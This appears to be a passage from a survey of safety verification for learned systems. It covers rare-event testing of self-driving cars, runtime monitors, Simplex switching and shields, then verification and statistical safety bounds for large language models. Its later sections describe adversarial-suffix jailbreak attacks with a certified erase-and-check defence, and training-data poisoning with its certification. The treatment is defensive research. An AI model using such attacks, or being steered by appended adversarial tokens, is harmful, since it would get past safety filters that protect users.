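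In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues sped up the testing of a self-driving car by changing the behaviour of the surrounding cars only at critical moments. They trained these cars by reinforcement learning, leaving out the long stretches of each run in which nothing dangerous happened. They report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The resulting crash rate still depends on how accurately the original simulation represents ordinary drivers.

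Testers also have to find out which situations are dangerous for a particular car. An earlier method by Feng and others did this with a stand-in for the tested car, based on human driving data. Fremont and colleagues point out that such a stand-in may not capture the subtleties of a car with learned components.

Splitting avoids altering the probabilities. It divides the path to a failure into stages, and restarts the simulation from the runs that have got furthest. The failure rate is the product of the probabilities of the stages:

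p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

In the wind example, the vehicle can fail at the third step only if its error after two steps is more than 0.75 metres. Suppose we simulate two steps 3,200 times. About one run in 32, or 100 runs, gets past 0.75 metres. We continue each of these 20 times with new gusts, and about 100 of the 2,000 continuations fail. The estimate is

1/32 × 1/20 = 1/640

The typical error is about 15 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent for plain sampling with the same number of simulated steps. The advantage is greater for rarer failures. If a one-in-a-million failure could be divided into six independent stages, each with probability 1/10, about 5,400 partial runs per stage would give an error of 10 per cent.

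Splitting needs some way to tell that a run is getting closer to failure, such as a falling margin. Splitting works for a vehicle that drifts off course gradually. It would help much less with a detector that suddenly misses a pedestrian, because nothing earlier in the runs would show which ones to restart.

Adaptive stress testing also uses the probabilities of events, but to find the most likely failure rather than to estimate a failure rate. A search program, often based on reinforcement learning, chooses a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts. It gets a higher reward for likely disturbances and a large bonus for causing a failure.

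Suppose the gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and have no upper limit. A single gust of 1 metre would push the vehicle to the edge of the permitted range. So would a gust of 0.4 metres followed by one of 0.8, and this sequence is about 12 times as likely. Ordinary falsification could return either, because it only compares margins, but adaptive stress testing would rank the second higher. Knowing which failure is more likely helps engineers decide what to fix first. However, they can't calculate a failure rate from the probability of one failing run, because they don't know how many other runs fail.

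### From the simulator to the test track

All of these results describe the simulator. Fremont and colleagues checked some of their results on a test track in California, using a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform. They had built a detailed digital copy of the track for the simulations. They selected seven cases from the simulated runs and repeated each two to five times on the track.

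| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3 per cent) were also safe. If simulation results were unrelated to track results, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests, which matters because eight people needed half a day just to set up the equipment.

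The percentages are very uncertain. Even if we treat the eight runs as independent, the true rate at which unsafe cases recur could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent. Results for a single case also varied widely. In one case that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. In another, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in the first track run.

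Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand. The team therefore measured what actually happened in four track runs and re-simulated each one five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two runs in distance or time. On average, the simulated runs differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and from one another by only 1 to 4.

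If this deviation had a small enough limit, engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road. For example, if a simulated run met a distance requirement with a margin of 6 metres, a real run that deviated by less than that could still be safe. But the safest cases chosen for the track had simulated margins of only about 3 metres, so this argument doesn't work with deviations of 5 metres or more.

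The track runs also showed which parts of the driving system had failed. In the collision, the perception network did not detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, the system wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four failures were planning faults, in which the car switched between giving way and driving on. Tests of the perception network alone would have missed them.

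### Learned simulators

Engineers increasingly train a model to imitate a system or its surroundings instead of programming every detail, which can make searching for failures much faster. ARIsTEO, one of the tools in the competition, is designed for simulations that take hours. It fits a simple model to a few runs, looks for failures in that model, and tries each one on the original simulator. If the failure does not occur, the tool uses that run to improve the model. An inaccurate model can waste time or make the tool miss a failure, but it cannot produce a false counterexample because each failure is checked on the original simulator.

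Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, also use a learned model to rule out parts of the search. They study ordinary control software with several branches. A program with four branches can follow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of branches over ten time steps. The method replaces the physical system with a neural network, then bounds the margin for whole groups of sequences at once. It skips groups that the bounds prove safe and searches the rest for failures. The researchers report that this sped up the search by up to 98.27 per cent on a water tank and a car engine.

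As with the quadrotor benchmark, the proofs depend on a bound on the network's approximation error, which the method takes as given. If the real error is larger, a group that contains failures may look safe, and the search will skip it. This bound is hard to establish because most recorded runs are uneventful, so a learned model has the least data about the situations where failures happen.

Learned simulators can also generate the images that a car's cameras would see. This could reduce the difference between computer graphics and real images, which Fremont and colleagues list as a possible cause of their discrepancies. But a generated image may leave out a pedestrian specified in the scene, and the tester would then wrongly blame the perception network for missing the pedestrian. Each failure therefore needs a check that the image matches the scene.

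## Monitoring and overriding a learned component at run time

Engineers do most verification and testing before a system goes into use, under assumptions that may later fail. The proof for the car in a crosswind, for example, assumes limits on changes in the wind and on the sensor's error. An onboard program can check the wind by comparing successive readings, but it can't check the sensor's error directly because it has no access to the car's true position.

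Even if every assumption holds, a probabilistic guarantee allows some bad runs. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system certified as safe with probability 0.99 may currently be in one of the unsafe runs. A runtime monitor tries to detect such a run. Deciding how to respond is a separate task, and detection is of little use if the response is poor.

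### Monitoring requirements over time

A monitor for signal temporal logic (STL) checks measurements against a formula as they arrive. It cannot compute the final margin until the run is over, so it computes a range that must contain that margin. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives an efficient algorithm for computing this range.

Suppose the gap to the car in front must stay above 50 metres for ten seconds, and the sensor reads from 0 to 200 metres. The margin is the smallest reading in that time minus 50. After readings of 62 and 57 metres, the final margin can be at most 7 metres and could still fall to −50. A reading of 48 lowers the maximum to −2, so the run has violated the requirement whatever the later readings are. The tool *mstlo* (2026) can report this immediately instead of waiting for the ten seconds to end.

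If the readings are exact, a definite verdict is correct for every possible continuation of the run. The monitor therefore gives no false alarms and misses no violation at the sampled moments, but its alarm comes too late to prevent the violation. The monitor can also hide later violations, a problem that *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls violation masking. If the gap recovers to 60 metres and then drops to 49, the upper limit stays at −2 and does not reflect the new violation.

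Such monitors need little computing power. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a test in a real autonomous vehicle in which a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, checked 60 formulas 85 times a second for two hours without missing a deadline.

### Warning before a violation

To warn earlier, a monitor has to predict the rest of the run. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues use a network that predicts future states from past ones, and compute the margin of the predicted run. They then use conformal prediction to find a number C such that

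P(predicted margin − true margin ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

The monitor raises an alarm unless the predicted margin is greater than C. Suppose δ is 10 per cent and C is 4 metres. The monitor then raises no alarm at a predicted margin of 6 metres but raises one at 3 metres, even though the run may turn out to be safe.

Under this guarantee, at most 10 per cent of all runs can violate the requirement without a warning. If only 1 per cent of runs violate it, the monitor could miss every violation and still meet the guarantee. To ensure that it misses at most a tenth of those violations, engineers would need to set δ to 0.1 per cent, which requires at least 999 calibration runs and usually a larger C. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a larger C produces more of them. The guarantee also covers only one check, at a time fixed in advance, so a monitor that checks repeatedly needs a smaller δ for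 each check.

A second version of the method puts error bounds around the predicted states and computes the worst margin within them. Engineers can reuse these bounds when the requirement changes, whereas C is valid for only one formula. But the bounds must hold at all future steps simultaneously, which tends to make the warnings more conservative.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Conformal monitors assume that the current run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the approach to changed conditions. A monitor can also look for signs that conditions have changed, such as inputs unlike the training data.

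Checking whether a proof covers an input is easy when a network has a few physical inputs. A proof about the toy network covers inputs in [−1, 1], and a program can compare each input with those limits. Limits on pixel brightness don't help with a camera, because a picture of a snowstorm stays within them too.

Detectors for images give each picture a score for how unusual it is. The score may be the distance between the network's internal values for this picture and those for the most similar training pictures, or the error a second network makes when it compresses and reconstructs the picture. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

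Engineers can control the rate of false alarms by setting the threshold from the scores of familiar pictures. They can't guarantee a rate of missed alarms, because they have no representative sample of pictures that nobody expected. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed ones. Suppose familiar pictures have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and snowy pictures have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.64 misses 9 per cent of the snowy pictures and gives false alarms on 5 per cent of the familiar ones. At ten pictures a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average. Reducing this to one an hour requires a threshold of about 4.03, which misses 85 per cent of the snowy pictures. Combining the scores of several pictures helps, but the similarity of successive pictures limits the benefit.

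A network may also be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one, for example by detecting a pedestrian in snow but missing one on a clear day.

### What an alarm is worth

*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It measures whether acting on an alarm improves the result, and this measure often conflicted with the usual measures of accuracy and timing. Changing the action an alarm triggered could improve the outcome without making the monitor beneficial overall. For five of eight combinations of monitor and action, the selected threshold produced no alarms on the test data.

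Outperforming random alarms was weak evidence that a monitor is useful. A decoy monitor whose signal the researchers had inverted also outperformed random alarms of the same frequency in all four test settings.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to act on an alarm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor, and a switch that transfers control to the backup. In the traditional version, engineers verify everything except the high-performance controller, so it can be a neural network of any size, and they can retrain it without repeating the proof.

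The difficult part is the switching rule. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the backup simply brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so the backup needs 50 metres. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check. The rule is therefore to switch if

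clear distance < 50 + 2 = 52 metres

If the distance is at least 52 metres at one check, it will be at least 50 metres at the next, and the backup can still stop in time. With one check per second, the threshold would be 70 metres.

The calculation assumes that the car's speed stays constant until it brakes. If the learned controller could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during the 0.6 seconds before braking starts, the car would cover 12.4 metres and reach 21.2 metres per second. It would then need another 44.9 metres to stop, so the threshold would rise to 57.3 metres.

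Like the proofs, this rule depends on a model of the world. On the wet road from the earlier stop-sign example, the backup would need 60 metres to stop, so the 52-metre rule would not prevent a crash.

### Checking a certificate during operation

For more complicated systems, a certificate function can take the place of the stopping distance. Henzinger and colleagues built the runtime check for neural certificates mentioned earlier. Their monitor does not need to know how the controller works, only the limits on its commands. At each step it does the following:

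1. Compute an over-approximation of all states reachable within the lookahead period.
2. If this set contains no unsafe state, continue.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and the unsafe one for a point where the barrier function B is zero.
4. Check the barrier conditions in the linear region around that point, then in neighbouring regions within reach.
5. If a check fails, give a warning or switch to a backup.

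The certificate is a ReLU network, so each region requires checking only a set of linear inequalities.

The method was tested on a satellite approaching another satellite, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average when looking up to 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds and 253 seconds to prove the two smallest certificates, and timed out after two hours on a certificate with eight layers of 16 units. For that certificate, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when looking 40 steps ahead and in 164 when looking 200 steps ahead.

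These violations are places where the certificate's conditions fail. The satellite might never have reached them, or might have stayed safe anyway, so the figures don't give a false-alarm rate. The average check time is also not quite enough for the guarantee, which requires every check to finish within the control interval. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region, where a delay matters most.

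### Building a shield

A shield works on individual actions. It either gives the learned component a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a program builds the shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings, called an abstraction.

The program treats the problem as a game. The environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the abstraction, and the system chooses an action. The system loses if it ever violates the specification. The program works backwards from the losing states and removes every state from which the environment can force a loss. The remaining states are the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions guaranteed to keep the system inside it.

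One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. If the valve must stay open for one more second, the tank could overflow from any level above 97 litres. The limit is 95 litres with two seconds left and 93 with three. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. For similar reasons, it blocks closing the valve below 4 litres. The full game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

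The shield's guarantee depends on the abstraction being correct. If observations contradict the abstraction, for example because the tank leaks, the construction treats the game as won, so the shield allows every action from then on. Engineers would need a separate alarm for this case.

### Effects on reward and safety

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the downside of using a shield when some risk is unavoidable. Their program is given the possible moves but has to estimate the probabilities while the agent learns. The shield normally allows an action only if, on a pessimistic estimate, the agent can then stay safe with at least 95 per cent probability for a set number of steps.

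In the "gravity" task, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. In "crossroads", it chooses between a safe road and a risky one with higher rewards, each 100 steps long. The table gives the average reward and the probability of an unsafe run after training.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe |
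|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

With a lookahead of 100 steps, the shield removed nearly all the unsafe runs, but the reward fell by 73 per cent in gravity and 46 per cent in crossroads. Shorter lookaheads had no effect in crossroads because the danger on the risky road was too far away.

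Other studies found no such loss. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shielded agents needed less data to reach the same performance. But in its benchmarks every unsafe state carried a negative reward, so avoiding those states also improved the score. A shield is likely to reduce performance mainly in tasks where taking risks increases the reward.

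The gravity results also show that more than 5 per cent of runs can be unsafe under a 95 per cent threshold. With a lookahead of 50 steps, 13.2 per cent were unsafe. This shield applies the threshold to each decision separately and does not account for the risks already taken in the run.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the failure probability and avoid interfering with agents that already meet it. Suppose a robot is sent at random to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain failure, and the permitted failure probability is 50 per cent. A robot that takes the bad door only in the first room meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in the second, but a robot that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the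 current room, so to rule out certain failure it must block the bad door in at least one room, which interferes with a robot that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues instead build shields from records of earlier runs. These shields keep the guarantee and gradually allow more behaviour, but may need many records.

### Backups, sensors and frequent overrides

All of this requires a backup. A car can usually brake to a stop, though stopping on a motorway may be dangerous, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. If the backup has a proof, the size of its certified region limits the learned controller's freedom. For the eight-dimensional quadrotor controller described earlier, that region was 0.1 per cent of the states, so a learned controller with this backup would have almost no room to operate. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions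 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, widen the region by switching between several backups. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. Before accepting a new command, the architecture checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it could not, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the architecture is safe and used it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The system still needs a safe plan to start with and an accurate model for predicting its motion.

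Faulty sensors are harder to deal with, because the monitor often relies on the same readings as the learned controller. If the distance reading can be up to 5 metres too long, the car's threshold can be raised from 52 to 57 metres. But no threshold helps if the camera network misses the obstacle. A separate sensor such as radar could detect it, provided the sensor doesn't fail in the same conditions. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report their uncertainty and output "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system can respond. This works only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable. Large measurement errors can also prevent a monitor from reaching a useful verdict. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) tested a vehicle emissions monitor that allows for noise. It reached the expected verdict in most low-noise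 cases, but in others it rejected the recording as invalid.

A cautious rule can also override the learned controller so often that the system becomes useless. In steady traffic at 20 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres is common, so a 52-metre rule would leave the backup in control for most of the trip. The 52-metre threshold comes from modelling the car in front as a fixed obstacle. If that car can't brake harder than 5 metres per second squared, it also needs at least 40 metres to stop, and the threshold drops to 12 metres. This makes the system usable, but the guarantee no longer covers cases where the car in front crashes and stops almost instantly.

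Better switching rules can reduce overrides without such an assumption. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives its rule from a barrier function. In simulations of a small power grid, the rule switched to the backup only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues instead return control to the network and retrain it after it gives a potentially unsafe command. In the power grid simulations, this retraining was effective in preventing further violations by the network.

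## Applying the methods to large language models

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A program uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After training, each run computes a fixed function, so the methods described so far apply in principle, but several features of language models make these methods hard to apply in practice.

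The first difficulty is that text is discrete, so a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a verifier can allow small changes to those numbers instead. The result is hard to interpret, because points near a word's embedding usually correspond to no word. The verifier can instead allow words to be replaced by synonyms, but a ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word already has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) avoids listing them by enclosing the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex region. This covers every version of the sentence, along with many points that correspond to no sentence.

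A language model's output is also harder to bound than a class label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out that changing one token affects all later ones, and that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it can produce about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens.

There is also no agreed formula for harmful text. Proofs about language models therefore concern simpler properties, such as whether the most likely next token stays the same. Finally, the models are very large. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than the image classifier VGG-16, but many later models have billions.

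### How bounds pass through attention

Language models are usually transformers, a type of network that uses attention layers to combine information from different tokens. For the token it is processing, an attention layer computes a query q. For each token i that it can draw on, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. All of these are lists of numbers. Apart from a scaling factor, the layer then computes

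sᵢ = q · kᵢ
pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))
output = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ

The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain quantities by fixed weights, which zonotopes handle exactly, but attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, first in the scores and again in the output. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, name these products as a reason transformers are so difficult to verify.

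Suppose a query and a key are single numbers that depend on the same change e in the input, where e lies in [−1, 1]:

q = 1 + e
k = 1 − e

Their product is 1 − e², which lies in [0, 1]. Interval analysis gives [0, 4], because it allows q and k to be 2 at the same time. A linear method can use the bounds qk ≤ 2q and qk ≤ 2k. Each allows values up to 4, but their average is also a valid bound:

qk ≤ q + k = 2

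Other weighted averages are valid too, so a program can tune the weights, much as alpha-beta-CROWN tunes the slopes for ReLUs. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two adjustable linear domains for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. A polynomial zonotope can store 1 − e² exactly, but the expressions grow as they pass through further layers.

Softmax adds another source of error. Suppose a layer attends to two tokens whose scores can each be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the tokens' values are 10 and 11, the output is their weighted average, which lies between 10.27 and 10.73. But a verifier that bounds each weight separately gives a range of about 5.6 to 15.4, because it doesn't require the weights to add up to 1.

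*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) identifies that verifiers relax softmax without accounting for what follows it, and optimises softmax exactly instead. This is feasible because raising one token's score always moves the softmax-weighted average towards that token's value. The average is therefore largest when the high-value tokens have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. A program can sort the tokens by value and try each dividing point, so for n tokens it checks about n combinations instead of 2ⁿ.

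This calculation is exact only if the scores can vary independently. It also gives a loose bound on the output when the bounds on the scores are loose. If each of the two scores could vary by 10, each weight could be almost anything between 0 and 1, and the verifier could show little more than that the output lies between 10 and 11. In a real model, the values are uncertain too, and each layer's errors carry over to the next.

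### What verifiers have proved about transformers

Early work on language focused on classifiers, which give a sentence a label such as "positive". *NLP Verification* (2024) describes DeepT, which uses zonotopes to check whether replacing words with synonyms can change a transformer's answer. The sentence classifier in the 2026 verification competition is much simpler. It has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. Proofs about it don't cover the program that turns a sentence into those numbers.

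The competition also included two vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. Ladner and colleagues report that one has two layers and the other three, and that each has three attention heads (units that compute attention separately) and about 70,000 parameters. The designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants after training and is therefore affine. Layer normalisation divides by a measure of spread computed from the current input, so a verifier would have to bound another nonlinear step.

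The task was to prove that the classification of a small colour photograph stays the same if each input value changes by up to 1/255 of its range. Each tool had 100 seconds per proof, for 100 photographs on each of two networks. Apart from ACT, no tool claimed more than 123 of the 200 proofs. The designers had removed the easy photographs and most of those with counterexamples, so this is not a success rate for ordinary photographs. But the networks classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and are thousands of times smaller than a model with a billion parameters.

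*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The method is used to certify that the most likely next token, out of all 50,257, stays the same when the embeddings change by up to a given amount. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified this for 20 of 50 samples. Replacing a word changes its embedding by far more than that.

These certificates are also weaker than proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through testing. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54 per cent of the samples, but some certificates in the tests were false. With a factor of 2, the tests found no false certificates in 450 cases from GPT-2 and a smaller model, but this doesn't show that a factor of 2 is always enough.

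In 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen introduced ZonoGPT, an abstract domain intended for large GPT models. In the same year, Ladner and Althoff wrote that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model and that bounds through attention often become too loose to be useful.

### Proofs based on how a network works

A verifier normally treats a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers who understand the algorithm the weights implement may be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in their 2024 paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its answers.

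"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers with one attention layer, trained to find the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list.

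The networks had learned to give the most attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output. A shorter proof can follow these two steps, first bounding how much attention the largest number gets and then how far the other numbers can interfere with copying it. The proof covers many lists at once, but it uses worst-case bounds instead of exact calculations, so the proved accuracy is lower. Across 102 proof strategies compared on 151 trained networks, shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but a more faithful understanding of the network gave tighter ones.

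The main obstacle was noise in the weights that fits no simple pattern. Suppose a calculation adds 64 leftover terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.8 in size, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 6.4. Over several steps, such allowances can make the bound useless.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proofs ran three times as fast as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so the proofs are useful for testing the explanation of how the networks work rather than for saving time. Nobody has a comparably complete explanation of how a large language model works.

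For larger models, researchers often train a replacement network to imitate part of a layer. Its units are easier to label, for example as responding to text about pathogens. A safety auditor might block a request when such a unit is active, which is sensible only if the replacement behaves like the original. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the difference between the original calculation M and its replacement R:

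‖M(h) − R(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in a set H

Here h is the layer's internal input, and H contains the values produced by alternative wordings of a sentence. In GPT-2, the difference was larger in later layers. Attacks also produced larger differences there, so the increase is not due only to loose bounds.

Retraining one replacement network on sets of inputs reduced the proved limit on the difference by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 most active units were guaranteed to stay among the most active when the wording changed. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases.

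These proofs cover one layer at a time. Connecting them would require showing that every output of one layer lies in the input set assumed for the next, as in an assume-guarantee contract. Ladner and Althoff have not yet shown this. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the assumed input set was about five times too small.

### Statistical guarantees over prompts

Sampling is much easier to apply to large models. A tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws from it at random, and has a person or another model judge the answers. The binomial bounds described earlier then give an upper limit on the failure rate, regardless of how many parameters the model has. For example, if 1,000 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the rate is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

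At this limit of 0.3 per cent, a model that receives 100 million prompts a day would give 300,000 harmful answers daily. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, the limit rises to 0.375 per cent. The result also applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts, which may not resemble what users ask.

Some certificates cover every prompt of a certain form instead. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues introduced one in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, for attacks that add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Their program removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the attack cannot succeed if the filter flags that request.

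With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method certifiably detected 92 per cent of harmful requests and passed 94 per cent of safe ones. This takes at most 21 checks per prompt. If an attacker could insert tokens anywhere, guarding against just three in a 50-token prompt would take 20,876 checks. The guarantee also depends on what the filter classifies as harmful.

Randomised smoothing needs a similar way to judge outputs when they are text, because differently worded answers may mean the same thing. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues use a classifier to sort a model's answers into categories, and their theory allows for a bounded classifier error rate. They also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough, with little loss. This reduction matters because each sample requires running a large model.

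Certificates can also cover tampering with the training data. One method for classifiers divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. Each training example affects only one model, so if the winning answer leads by 60 votes to 40, an attacker must alter at least ten examples to change the result. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* explains that this argument does not apply directly to text generation, because the vote on each token depends on the tokens before it. The paper's certificates give the minimum number of training examples an attacker needs to produce a specific harmful text.

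### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular unlikely one, using transformers with one, two and four layers and precisely defined distributions of prompts. The true probabilities, which they measured with more than four billion samples, ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

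One approach used importance sampling and searched for prompts that make the token more likely. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and extrapolated. For example, suppose the token's score minus the highest competing score follows a normal distribution with mean −6 and standard deviation 1. The token would then score highest about once in a billion prompts, even if it never did in the sample. The calculation would be badly wrong if extreme scores were more common than a normal distribution predicts.

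Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Neither gives a guaranteed limit. A single token is also much easier to recognise than a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues applied a related idea to larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test prompt, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose with the number of prompts, and used that trend to predict the highest in a much larger set. The forecasts worked for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set, but they assume that future prompts come from the same distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is an attempt to set guaranteed limits on the probability of harmful output instead of estimating it.

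### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework that does not depend on understanding a model's billions of parameters. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a limit.

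Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a power grid. The world model describes the grid's physics and the possible changes in demand, and the specification sets limits on voltage. Operators install the controller only if the verifier proves that the voltage stays within those limits. The AI system can be arbitrarily large and opaque because the proof is about the controller. Vericoding works the same way, with the precise rules of a programming language as the world model.

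The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The original plan was to develop a language and tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as energy and transport.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that adequate world models are not available for the threats that matter most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, a verifier would need an extremely accurate model of human biology and detailed measurements of the people who might be exposed. Dickson did not expect more capable AI to solve this soon, because much of the missing information has to come from observing the physical world.

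Supporters reply that a world model does not have to be complete. It can allow a range of possible behaviours where the facts are uncertain, and the proof has to hold for all of them. AI systems could help write the models, which people would check and test by experiment. A runtime monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when they differ.

These replies are convincing for a power grid, because engineers know its physics well and it has established limits on voltage and current. They are much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because a world model would have to predict what people do with the chatbot's answers. If the model allowed for every possible reaction, almost no useful answer could be proved safe. A monitor also helps little if the harm happens long after the conversation, where the monitor cannot detect it.

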